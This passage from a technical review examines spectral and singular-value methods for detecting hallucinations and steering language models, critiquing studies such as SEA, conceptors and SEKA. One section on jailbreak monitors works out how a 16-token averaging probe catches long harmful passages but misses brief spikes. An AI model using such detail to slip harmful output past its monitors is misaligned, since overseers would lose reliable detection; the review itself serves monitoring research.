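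The size of the effect is unclear. The gap between 0.52 and 0.05 would make detection trivial, and Noël reports an AUROC of 1.0, but the same paper gives an average difference of only −0.035 for this model and these layers, less than a tenth of that gap. Without the context, the AUROC was 0.497, about chance, so at best the measure detects a conflict between two parts of a text and can't recognize a false statement that stands alone.

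### Valid proofs

The largest effects come from mathematical proofs. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, ran seven models on 454 proofs of competition problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Valid proofs had a lower HFER in all seven. With the best measure and layer for each model, the averages for valid and invalid proofs were 2.1 to 3.3 standard deviations apart, and a single threshold classified 86 to 96 percent of proofs correctly, compared with 57 percent for always answering "invalid".

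These figures depend on a questionable correction of the labels. Noël inspected proofs that Lean had rejected but the spectral threshold classified as valid, and relabeled some of them as valid. Correcting labels only where they disagree with a detector tends to raise the detector's score. The number relabeled also ranged from 33 when Qwen2.5 7B processed the proofs to 51 with Llama 3.2 1B, although a proof's validity doesn't depend on which model processes it. In an audit of 51 relabeled proofs, two raters judged 65 percent to be logically structured but rejected on technical grounds. Another 14 percent were incomplete and contained text admitting failure.

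A measure could also separate the groups by style, because people wrote the 154 proofs originally labeled valid and models generated the 300 labeled invalid. To test this, Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In Llama 3.2 1B, the last layer's HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378, or 1.1 standard deviations. This is much better evidence than the main comparison that HFER responds to logical errors, although the effect is only about a third as large as it was there.

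Smoothness, another of the measures, doesn't seem to match its definition. It must lie between 0 and 1, because the Dirichlet energy can't be negative or exceed its maximum. Yet Noël reports averages as high as 1.012 in Llama 3.2 3B and as low as −0.144 in Phi-3.5-mini. The study's largest effect, 3.3 standard deviations, comes from smoothness in Phi-3.5-mini, so that result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

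Accuracy was also lower when Noël chose thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another. It ranged from 74 to 84 percent with a single split, and from 83 to 86 percent with repeated splits in which Noël also selected the measure and layer. A threshold chosen on Llama 3.1 8B was 94 percent accurate on that model but 49 to 52 percent accurate on three others. Noël estimates that calibrating the method for a new model takes about 50 labeled proofs, which qualifies the claim that the method requires no training.

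The log-probability that the model assigns to a proof, which requires no graph, separated good proofs from bad ones slightly better than the HFER did. In a proof search with Llama 3.1 8B, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.971 for the entropy of the model's predictions and 0.962 for the HFER. Combining log-probability with the HFER raised the AUROC to 0.988, so the HFER adds some information.

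On ordinary written mathematics, the effect in Llama 3.2 1B shrank from 3.0 to 0.78 standard deviations. The Fiedler value was the best measure there, and accuracy on a balanced sample was 68 percent.

### When nearly every call looks suspicious

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) applies the same measures to models that call external tools, such as a calendar or a payment system. A hallucinated call may use a function that doesn't exist or fill in a wrong value. In the paper's main result, a detector for Llama 3.1 8B that uses only the smoothness in layer 26 catches 213 of 217 hallucinated calls, or 98.2 percent.

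The detector's precision, the share of flagged calls that are really hallucinations, is 23.6 percent. Since it catches 213 hallucinations, it must flag about 900 of the 1,000 calls in the test. Flagging all 1,000 would catch every hallucination with a precision of 21.7 percent, so the detector is hardly better than reviewing everything. Its AUROC of 0.541 is also close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The high catch rate doesn't support Noël's interpretation that Llama's attention collapses into noise when it hallucinates, because nearly every call crosses the detector's threshold.

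Combinations of measures did better. For Mistral 7B, five measures from different layers reached an AUROC of 0.900. At one threshold, they caught 82 percent of hallucinated calls with 60.5 percent precision, flagging about 280 calls in 1,000. The best combinations for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama scored 0.875 and 0.845. With four measures in each of 32 layers, there are about 265 million possible sets of five, so the chosen set needs testing on fresh calls. The best sets had little in common between models, and Noël advises recalibrating whenever the model or the type of tool changes.

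Studies disagree even about the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Noël found that detection got worse at higher temperatures, while Binkowski and colleagues found that it got better, even after they balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

### Difficult input without any error

High graph frequency can reflect the complexity of the input. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B lists of three-digit numbers from ten kinds of process. Some lists were constant, some repeated with periods from 2 to 64, and others were chaotic. They excluded any beginning-of-text token from the graph, which should reduce the influence of massive activations at that position.

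More complex lists had a higher HFER and a less connected attention graph, and their energy was spread over more eigenvectors. These differences grew with list length, and the same broad pattern appeared in other Llama models and in Phi-4 and SmolLM3. Some kinds of list differed clearly on these measures even though the model's prediction errors on them were about the same.

Nothing in these lists is false or invalid, so a high HFER doesn't by itself indicate an error. If models make more mistakes on complicated inputs, the HFER will predict mistakes just because it tracks complexity. Bao and colleagues didn't study hallucination, but their result suggests that studies of it could control for complexity by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, or at least to questions of similar difficulty. Noël's damaged proofs come closest to this comparison.

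### Using every eigenvalue

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, uses all the eigenvalues of each layer's Laplacian instead of a few summary measures. The method treats them as the energy levels of a physical system and calculates quantities such as free energy and heat capacity at 20 temperatures. For example, the free energy is

F(β) = −(1/β) · log Σ e^(−βλ), with the sum running over all eigenvalues λ.

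A large β emphasizes the smallest eigenvalues, while a small β gives all the eigenvalues similar weight. Khazem adds 30 values describing the spacing between eigenvalues. This gives 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a 32-layer model. A logistic regression uses these numbers to predict hallucination.

Across six models and six benchmarks, the average AUROC was 6.5 points higher than with LapEigvals and 2.4 points higher than with Noël's four measures. The regression has more inputs than examples on two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA (817 questions) and MATH-500 (500 questions).

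Khazem also tested a detector whose score is computed without labels. It assumes that the eigenvalues rarely lie close together in correct answers, as in a random matrix, but are spaced as if independent in hallucinations. The score measures how far the spacing deviates from the random-matrix pattern, and the detector's average AUROC was 0.71. Correct answers deviated less than hallucinations on mathematics but more on other benchmarks, so one still needs some labeled examples from each type of task to know whether a high or a low score indicates a hallucination.

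Khazem's features depend only on the attention weights, whereas three of Noël's four measures also use hidden states. Khazem's higher scores suggest that much of the evidence of hallucination is in the attention pattern alone. But Khazem's regression also receives far more numbers per layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much hidden states would add. A graph filter would act on the activation matrix H, so if most of the evidence is in the attention pattern, removing a graph-frequency band from H may leave most of that evidence in place.

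### Following a reply token by token

To interrupt a jailbreak, in which a user's prompt bypasses a model's safety training, a detector has to work while the model is generating its reply. TrajGuard tracks the model's activations across the tokens of the reply. Other detectors track the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many possible tokens.

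Tracking entropy across tokens preserves information that an average loses. Suppose a model names the wrong capital city in a four-token answer. Its entropy might be 0, 0, 0, 4, with all the uncertainty at the name, or 1, 1, 1, 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so a detector based on the zero-frequency component can't distinguish them. Perplexity has the same limitation because it depends only on the average log-probability per token. In Li and colleagues' tests, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 50 to 76 percent.

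A probe can also score every token of a reply as the model generates it. Single scores are noisy, so monitors often average them over a window of recent tokens. This is a causal low-pass filter over token positions. Averaging M tokens multiplies a wave with frequency f, in cycles per token, by

|sin(πfM) / (M · sin(πf))|.

Averaging over M = 16 tokens keeps 96 percent of the amplitude of a wave with a period of 100 tokens and removes waves with periods of 16, 8, 4 or 2 tokens. Because a linear probe's score w·h is linear in h, smoothing the scores gives the same result as filtering the activations H over tokens and then taking the dot product with the probe's direction w.

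Whether smoothing helps depends on how long the behavior lasts. Suppose the scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a monitor may raise a false alarm in at most 1 percent of harmless 500-token replies. Without smoothing, the threshold must be about 4.1. Averaging over 16 tokens reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, so the threshold can drop to about 1.03.

| Harmful content | Caught without smoothing | Caught with a 16-token average |
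|---|---|---|
| Scores raised by 1 for 50 tokens | 5% | Most |
| Score raised by 6 at one token | 97% | Few |

The smoothed monitor does much better on the long passage but misses the brief spike, which adds only 6/16, or 0.375, to the average. To catch both, a system could run the two monitors together with slightly higher thresholds. Smoothing helps less in practice than in this example because activations at neighboring tokens are correlated, and the noise in their scores presumably is too. Smoothing also delays the alarm, since harmful content has to fill much of the window before the average rises enough.

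A similar trade-off appeared in the prompt-injection experiment with Persistent SAEs, where fast features worked best at first and slow features later on.

### From a signature to an intervention

A spectral signature can predict a failure without causing it. Suppose half of all questions are hard. The model gets 60 percent of the hard questions wrong and has a high HFER on 80 percent of them. For easy questions, the figures are 10 and 20 percent. If the HFER itself does not affect accuracy, the model is wrong on 50 percent of questions with a high HFER and 20 percent of the others. A high HFER is then a useful warning sign, but a filter that lowers it on every question leaves the overall error rate at 35 percent, because the questions are still just as hard.

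In the three-token example, a filter that replaces x with x − 0.5Lx turns the signal 4, 1, 4 into 3.4, 2.2, 3.4 and lowers the HFER from 0.18 to 0.03. The text now looks healthier by that measure, but the filter has only moved each token toward its neighbors, much as attention often does already. If the second token carried a wrong digit, averaging it with the tokens around it wouldn't produce the right one. The filter also isn't causal, because it used the second token to change the first.

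The detection studies contain little evidence about interventions. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël calls the method "diagnostic, not causal". The abstract mentions an ablation that traces the signature to induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. That may explain where the signature comes from, but it doesn't show that changing the signature would repair a proof.

Li and colleagues came closer to a test by disabling coordinates with large HSAD magnitudes while a model was generating text. The model then failed on questions it had answered correctly before, or replied in English instead of Chinese. This shows that the coordinates matter, but not that particular frequencies do, because disabling a coordinate removes all its frequencies. Large magnitudes may also simply identify coordinates with massive activations, which models rely on for many purposes. Finally, the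 examples show correct answers becoming wrong, whereas reducing hallucination requires making wrong answers correct.

A detector can improve a model's final output without changing its activations. Noël's proof search had Llama 3.1 8B generate 16 proofs for each problem and used the HFER to select one to submit. The submitted proof was correct for 34.2 percent of problems, compared with 29.8 percent when selecting by log-probability and 22.4 percent when selecting at random. Using both the HFER and log-probability raised this to 37.1 percent. The method requires generating all 16 proofs and works only if at least one of them is correct.

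## Filtering by singular values instead of by time

Several methods with "spectral" in their names edit activations while a model generates text, and some reduce false or biased answers. These methods rank directions in activation space by strength, then keep, weaken or drop whole directions. The ranking does not depend on how quickly activations change from token to token.

### Singular value decomposition in two dimensions

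Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For the activation matrix H,

H = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in activation space, each uᵢ is a pattern over tokens, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the i-th piece. The directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the patterns. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

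Take four tokens with two coordinates each:

(3, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (1, 3).

The coordinates always add up to 4, so the signal along v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 is 2.83 at every token. Their difference alternates between 2 and −2, so the signal along v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 alternates between 1.41 and −1.41. The singular values are the lengths of these two signals, 5.66 and 2.83. Their squares are 32 and 8, so the first direction holds 80 percent of the power. Dropping the second direction leaves (2, 2) at every token.

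This resembles a low-pass filter only because the alternation happened to lie along the weaker direction. If the tokens are (3, −1), (−1, 3), (3, −1), (−1, 3), the alternation is stronger than the mean, so keeping only the strongest direction removes the mean instead. As in the earlier eight-token example, reordering the tokens would not change the singular values.

The word "spectral" comes from linear algebra, where the spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues. The squared singular values of H are eigenvalues of HᵀH. Fourier analysis fits the same vocabulary because waves are the eigenvectors of any linear operation that treats all positions of a repeating sequence alike. In both cases a filter splits a signal into perpendicular pieces and multiplies each piece by a gain. For singular directions, the filtered matrix is

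H′ = H · Σ gᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ,

where a gain of 1 keeps a direction and a gain of 0 drops it. Removing a single direction this way is steering by projection.

### Gains between 0 and 1

Conceptors are a soft version of projection. Herbert Jaeger developed them to control recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, used them to steer language models. One collects activations for a concept, computes their correlation matrix R, and gives the direction with eigenvalue σ the gain

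γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²).

The parameter α, called the aperture, sets how strong a direction must be to pass. With α = 10, directions with eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 have gains of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. These are the Wiener gains from the discussion of overlapping signals, with noise power α⁻² assumed in every direction. Jaeger's recurrent networks produced patterns in time, but R is an average over activations and doesn't depend on their order.

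In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment. In two Gemma models, the ten strongest directions of the pooled activations contained at least 95 percent of the usual steering vector, which is the difference between the two ends' mean activations. The ten strongest from one end alone contained about 10 percent. Across their tests, conceptors produced degenerate outputs 13 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for additive steering.

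A conceptor multiplies activations, so it can't achieve every effect that additive steering can. They conclude the opposite from the 95 percent figure, but that doesn't follow. If an activation is (0, 4) and the steering vector is (1, 0), adding twice the vector gives (2, 4), but no gain can change the 0. A gain between 0 and 1 also preserves signs. If positive values along a direction mean agreeing with the user and negative values mean disagreeing, a pooled conceptor can keep or weaken both tendencies, but it can't turn one into the other.

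### Spectral Editing of Activations

The best-known method of this family targets hallucination and bias. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from questions that each have a good answer and a bad one, such as a factual and a hallucinated answer. They run the model on each question with the good answer, with the bad answer and with no answer supplied, and record the MLP's output at the last token each time. This gives a positive activation h⁺, a negative activation h⁻ and a neutral activation h for every question.

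They then compute two cross-covariance matrices, averaging over questions:

Ω⁺ = mean of h(h⁺)ᵀ and Ω⁻ = mean of h(h⁻)ᵀ.

An SVD of Ω⁺ ranks the directions of the neutral activations by how strongly they vary with the positive ones, and an SVD of Ω⁻ does the same for the negative ones. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) keeps the strongest directions from Ω⁺, enough to hold a share K of the total squared singular values. It discards the strongest directions from Ω⁻ and keeps the rest. K was 99.8 percent in the best run on truthfulness.

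These choices define two projections, P₊ and P₋. SEA applies both to the MLP output at every token in a number of the last layers and adds the results. If the two decompositions had the same directions, each direction would have one of four gains:

| Varies strongly with good answers | Varies strongly with bad answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |

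Many directions belong in the third row. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so with 2,000 questions, at least 2,096 directions never occur in the neutral activations. Their singular value is zero in both matrices. P₊ deletes these directions, while P₋ keeps them.

Finally, SEA rescales each coordinate so that its overall size across the prompt and completion is the same as before the edit. This is the only step in which one token affects another. It multiplies a coordinate by the same factor at every token, so it still can't separate slow variation from fast.

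A linear edit works only if good and bad answers differ along particular directions. For bias, the activations from good and bad answers looked much less separable, so Qiu and colleagues also built a nonlinear version. It passes each coordinate through a function φ, edits the result in the same way, and applies an approximate inverse of φ. For φ, they tried a hyperbolic tangent, an exponential linear unit and the squared exponential, exp(−z²/2α²).

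### Truthfulness

For truthfulness, Qiu and colleagues computed the projections from HaluEval, a collection of factual and hallucinated answers, and tested on TruthfulQA, so the edit had to transfer between datasets. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability, and MC2 measures the total probability it gives to the correct answers. The last column shows scores for whether free-form replies are both truthful and informative. All results are for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B.

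| Method | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.0 | 54.7 | 33.3 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 37.0 | 54.7 | – |
| DoLa | 33.0 | 60.8 | – |
| Induce-then-Contrast | 37.9 | 57.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, 1,000 examples | 35.7 | 54.6 | 42.6 |
| SEA, 4 layers | 38.3 | 55.3 | 35.3 |
| SEA, 21 layers | 39.4 | 57.2 | 33.7 |

Inference-Time Intervention, the linear steering baseline, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along fixed directions. DoLa instead changes the next-token scores by comparing layers, and Induce-then-Contrast changes them by comparing the model with a copy prompted to hallucinate.

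SEA has the best MC1, but two other methods have a better MC2. In free-form replies, the 21-layer version scores almost the same as prompting alone, and fine-tuning does much better than either version of SEA. The MC1 of 39.41 comes from the 21-layer version, which increases running time by 21 percent. The paper's introduction pairs that score with an increase of only 3.67 percent, which is the figure for the 4-layer version.

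The 2.5-point gain in MC1 is also the largest among the six models tested. The other five gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and 0.1 points is about one question out of 817.

In an ablation, applying P₋ alone, which deletes the directions that vary most with hallucinated answers, lowered MC1 from 37.0 to 34.9. Filtering out these directions therefore did not reduce hallucination by this measure. A hallucinated answer shares its topic and much of its wording with the factual answer to the same question, so these directions presumably carry a lot of information the model needs. Applying P₊ alone gave an even lower score of 26.6, as expected from a projection that deletes over half of all dimensions. Swapping the good and bad answers in the combined edit gave 35.1, so the edit's effect depends on which answers count as good.

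### Bias, and the cost to other abilities

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) asks questions about people from different social groups. In the version Qiu and colleagues used, the text always contains the answer, so "unknown" is always wrong. They drew the examples for the projections from the same benchmark. In LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, linear SEA raised accuracy only from 43.0 to 43.8 percent, and the squared-exponential version raised it to 56.2 percent. On questions where the stereotype is wrong, the share of stereotypical answers fell from 52.0 to 42.6 percent.

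Much of the improvement may come from the model answering "unknown" less often. The rate of those answers fell by 11.5 points while accuracy rose by 13.2. Mistral 7B, which already scored 94.6 percent without editing, gained only 1.1 points.

The squared exponential is an odd choice for an edit that has to be undone, because z and −z have the same value of φ, so no inverse can recover the sign. The paper's approximate inverse, −2α² log φ, returns z² rather than z, so a coordinate of −0.5 would come back as 0.25 even without any projection. Applying φ and this inverse without the projections would be a useful control, since it would show how much of the accuracy gain depends on them.

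The linear edits changed no score by more than 0.7 points on five tests of common sense, factual knowledge, mathematics and general knowledge. The nonlinear edit lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.8 to 51.9. It also lowered the score on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, by about a third, from 22.8 to 14.9. By the definition of separability used here, linear SEA has a small effect and does little damage to other abilities, while nonlinear SEA has a large effect on bias but causes more factual errors.

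Later results for SEA are weak. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on three newer models. In tests of steering the models to express emotions, SEA raised the score by 6 percent over the unsteered models, while a difference-in-means vector raised it by 236 percent. In 20-turn conversations about assigned concepts, at most 2 percent of replies under SEA expressed the concept, no more than without steering. On TruthfulQA, SEA raised Gemma 2 9B's combined score for truthful and informative replies from 79.5 to 79.7.

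The first two tests put SEA at a disadvantage, because inserting a concept into neutral text requires adding something, and SEA, like a conceptor, can only rescale what is already there. The TruthfulQA result is more damaging, because Qiu and colleagues designed SEA to improve truthfulness. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, lists dependence on the calibration data and on the location of the edit as SEA's limitation.

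### The weakest band of the unembedding matrix

Dropping weak directions relies on the assumption that they matter little. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, tested this assumption in the LLaMA-2 models using directions from the unembedding matrix. This matrix converts the last layer's residual stream into a score for each of 32,000 vocabulary items, and its SVD ranks the residual stream's directions by how strongly they can affect those scores. Cancedda divided the directions into 20 equally sized bands, each with 256 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

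The model predicts worse without the last band, even though that band has almost no direct influence on which word comes next. Cancedda removed bands after a chosen layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured the loss on 405 English texts. Even a mild filter after layer 3 (counting from 0) raised the loss significantly. When he filtered only the output of that layer's MLP, the loss stayed high until he restored the last band.

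The explanation involves attention sinks. An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to copy, and many heads then put most of the weight on the marker that begins every text. In LLaMA-2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector at that marker, almost entirely within the last band. This vector attracts the surplus attention but hardly affects the predicted words, and the last few layers erase it.

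Cancedda confirmed this by replacing the filtered part of each activation with the same part from another text at the same position, instead of deleting it. The marker has the same activation in every text, so the replacement changed the activations of all tokens except the marker. Restoring the last band then no longer produced a sudden drop in loss. The drop reappeared when he filtered only the marker.

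He then designed filters that always keep the last band. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, none of them in the last band, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. This increase is modest for so large a cut, but it still raises perplexity by about 31 percent.

The effect on generated text was larger. The model was asked to continue a passage about watching grizzly bears in Alaska. When a filter after layer 3 removed 10 percent of the directions but left the sink intact, the model wrote a coherent description of the animal. When a filter of similar size removed the weakest directions, the model repeated fragments such as "the E, the S". Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. If a model starts repeating itself after filtering, experimenters should therefore check whether the sink is intact before drawing conclusions about the component they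 removed.

A direction is "weak" here if it has a small singular value in the unembedding matrix, even if the activations along it are large. The vector at the first marker is one of the massive activations that can distort a Fourier spectrum, so ranking directions by the size of the activations would put its direction at or near the top. The same component can therefore rank last in one singular-value spectrum and first in another, and neither rank indicates whether the model can work without it. Similarly, a band with little power in a token-position spectrum may still carry something that later layers depend on.

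### Filtering the steering vector

Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering, which filters the steering vector rather than the activations. A steering vector computed as a difference between means contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. If the examples of angry text are mostly about traffic, the vector will push the model toward traffic as well as anger.

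They begin with examples of many concepts, average each concept's activations, and take the mean of these averages as a common center. The raw steering vector δ runs from that center to the target concept's average. Next they compute a scatter matrix S for each concept, which is the mean of hhᵀ after subtracting the center from every activation h. They combine the matrices into

A = S_target − r · (mean of S over the other concepts)

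and keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are directions along which the target's activations lie far from the center and those of other concepts do not. If P is the projection onto them, the new steering vector is v = Pδ.

In two dimensions, let the first coordinate measure anger and the second traffic. The raw vector is δ = (2, 2), so it contains as much traffic as anger. Suppose the angry examples also vary around their mean with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, which makes the rows of their scatter matrix (5, 4) and (4, 5). The other concepts have an average scatter of 1 along the anger coordinate and 7 along the traffic coordinate, because many of them have nothing to do with anger but differ in how much they mention traffic. With r = 1, A has the rows

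(4, 4) and (4, −2).

Its largest eigenvalue is 6, with an eigenvector proportional to (2, 1). Projecting δ onto this direction gives (2.4, 1.2), so the traffic component is now half the size of the anger component. With r = 3, the vector becomes about (2.3, 0.5).

Xenos and colleagues ran a similar test on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2. They chose training examples so that about 90 percent came from one topic. Without projection, this lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. With projection, the score was 0.543 and the similarity 0.071. Deleting the topic direction by hand gave 0.583, so the projection achieved most of that improvement without using topic labels.

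On the full benchmark, the projected vectors scored 75 to 151 percent higher than difference-in-means vectors, depending on the model, though a plain instruction in the prompt scored higher still. Part of the gain comes from measuring δ from the center of many concepts, because projection added less to such vectors (0.17 to 0.19 points) than to ordinary differences between means (0.28 to 0.36). The method has two settings that difference-in-means steering lacks, k and r, which the researchers tuned for each concept. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, it still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 comparisons.

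On TruthfulQA with Gemma 2 9B, the combined score for truthful and informative replies was 79.5 without steering, 84.8 with difference-in-means steering and 92.2 with the projected vector. This score can rise without a drop in false replies, because it also measures informativeness. When asked who really collects baby teeth from under pillows, Qwen3 8B without steering replied that it had no comment, which counts as true but uninformative. With the projected vector, it explained that the tooth fairy is a myth.

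All the filtering happens before the model runs. During generation, the method adds v at every token, scaled to a fixed fraction of that token's activation length. Huang therefore classifies it as the addition of a fixed vector and notes that projection alone doesn't make an edit respond to the model's current state. For 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, tuning gave k = 1, so v is the leading eigenvector of A with a suitable sign.

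### Editing attention keys

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, adapted SEA to a different purpose, making a model pay more attention to a passage that the user marks. Their method, SEKA, edits the keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives. To find the relevant directions, they compare the keys of the same passage when it appears alone, with a question that it answers, and with an unrelated question. Cross-covariances and an SVD then yield projections for each attention head, much as in SEA. In simplified form, the key k of every highlighted token becomes

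k′ = k + gPk,

where g sets the strength. A query q then scores the token at q·k + g(q·Pk), up to a constant scale. SEKA edits only those heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and unrelated questions.

In one test, the model is given an old fact and a new one that replaces it, with the new one highlighted, to see which it prefers. Qwen3 4B scored 45.0 percent without help, 57.7 percent when asterisks marked the new fact, and 99.0 percent with SEKA. PASTA, an earlier method that rescales the attention weights directly, reached 97.2 percent. SEKA is much faster, adding 0.03 seconds per prompt in Qwen3 8B compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA, because it doesn't need to store the full attention matrix.

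This depends only partly on the learned directions. Qwen3 4B still scored 95.0 percent with random projections in the same heads. A random projection that keeps half of the dimensions adds, on average, g/2 times the score a token already had, so it amplifies existing attention without encoding anything about relevance. The directions mattered far more in Gemma 3 12B, which scored 98.9 percent with learned projections and 63.1 percent with random ones.

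SEKA could reduce hallucination when the prompt contains the right answer but the model fails to use it. However, SEKA cannot check whether the highlighted text is correct. If that text were a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, the same edit would presumably make the model more likely to agree.

### The same gain at every frequency

All these methods extend linear steering from one direction to a weighted set of directions. In the table, D is the diagonal matrix of SEA's rescaling factors and C is a conceptor. The column n contains the strength of the added vector at each token, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. For SEKA, K contains one head's keys, and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each highlighted token and a 0 for the others.

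| Method | Edited matrix | Relation to linear steering |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | H(I − vvᵀ) | One direction with gain 0 |
| Unembedding bands | H Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ over the kept directions | Many directions with gain 0 |
| Conceptor | HC | Gains between 0 and 1 |
| SEA, linear | H(P₊ + P₋)D | Gains that can exceed 1 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | H + nv̂ᵀ | Addition, with a filtered vector |
| SEKA | K + gMKP | Amplified directions at chosen tokens |

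*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* describes another method of this kind, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which reduces toxic output without fine-tuning.

Filtering by unembedding bands, conceptors and linear SEA all multiply H from the right by some d × d matrix Q, so they act on every frequency alike, just as projection does. If the matrix F performs the DFT over token positions, then

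F(HQ) = (FH)Q.

The edit therefore multiplies the activations' component at every frequency by the same Q. If a direction has a gain of 0.3, all its frequency components, from the constant part to the fastest alternation, shrink to 30 percent of their original size, so their proportions stay the same.

The nonlinear version of SEA also applies the same function to every token, apart from the rescaling, though that function isn't a matrix multiplication. Contrastive Covariance Steering never filters H. SEKA treats tokens differently according to a list of positions that the user supplies. Shuffling the tokens along with that list would only reorder the edited keys in the same way, whereas shuffling the tokens would also change the values that a frequency filter produces.

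A successful edit of this kind is evidence that a behavior depends on certain directions, but it doesn't show whether the behavior's signal along those directions is constant, varies slowly or is confined to a single token. To find out which, one could compute the spectrum of the part the edit removes, H − H′, over token positions in many replies. If most of its power fell in a band where the rest of H has little, a frequency filter along the same directions might control the behavior with less damage than removing them entirely.

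## Steering whose strength varies over tokens or layers

Steering by addition normally uses the same strength at every token. With a strength of αₜ at token t, the edited activations are

H + avᵀ,

where a is the column of strengths. The edit adds a signal along v, and the spectrum of that signal is the spectrum of a. A constant strength changes only the zero-frequency component, as shown earlier, but a schedule of strengths can change any frequency. Unlike a filter, a schedule fixed in advance doesn't depend on what the activations already contain.

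### Schedules with the same mean

Suppose the strength at each token is drawn independently and is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean strength is 1 and the mean square is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the variance is 10 − 1 = 9. Because the draws are independent, the expected power from this variance is spread evenly over all frequencies. In a 100-token reply, each non-constant wave has an expected power of 0.09, compared with about 1 for the constant. Most of the total power is therefore noise, but little of it is in any narrow band. The average strength over all 100 tokens has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

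The table compares this schedule with three others in a 100-token reply.

| Strength | Mean | Variance | Frequencies that hold the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every token | 1 | 0 | None |
| 10 at a random 10% of tokens | 1 | 9 | All equally, on average |
| 20 at the first 5 tokens | 1 | 19 | Mostly periods longer than 5 tokens |
| 100 at the first token | 1 | 99 | All equally |

If a model responded linearly, and in the same way at every token, its average response would depend only on the mean steering strength, apart from effects cut off by the end of the reply. All four schedules would work about equally well, so any real advantage of one over another must come from nonlinearity or from the timing of the steering.

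### Steering a random share of the tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested random on-off steering, which they call Bernoulli sparse steering, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They built each steering vector from the ten SAE features that differed most between target and neutral texts. The tasks were to continue highly toxic prompts without toxicity, neutral text with fear, and neutral text with sadness. Separate classifiers scored the continuations of up to 128 tokens.

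In Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70 percent of the tokens achieved over 75 percent of the full effect. The experiments also included a block schedule, in which a single draw per reply determines whether the first 32 or 64 tokens are steered. The table shows results for Gemma.

| Schedule | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
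|---|---|---|---|
| Random, probability 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random, probability 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random, probability 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random, probability 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, in 90% of replies | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of replies | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

A block schedule and a random schedule that steer similar shares of tokens have similar mean strengths but very different spectra, since the block's variance is mostly at low frequencies. With 27 to 29 percent of tokens steered, the block does slightly better on both tasks, but by not much more than the reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. These results give little reason to think the schedule's frequency content matters much.

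The type of behavior matters more. Steering 11 percent of tokens gives almost half of the largest toxicity reduction in the table but only 5 percent of the largest gain in fear. Toxicity may reach a floor because removing a few offensive words leaves nothing for a classifier to flag.

Every condition used the same strength at steered tokens, so steering fewer tokens also lowered the mean strength across all tokens. Comparing steering half of the tokens with applying a constant vector at half the strength to every token would keep the mean equal and show whether leaving gaps between steered tokens helps. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, as one would expect if the mean matters.

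Text quality worsened as the share rose. On the toxicity task with Gemma, perplexity and repetition increased steadily. All variants restored each activation's original length, limited its component along v, and penalized repetition. In one test, these safeguards lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30. They also alter the added signal, so its spectrum only approximately matches that of the on-off schedule.

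### Letting a running average decide

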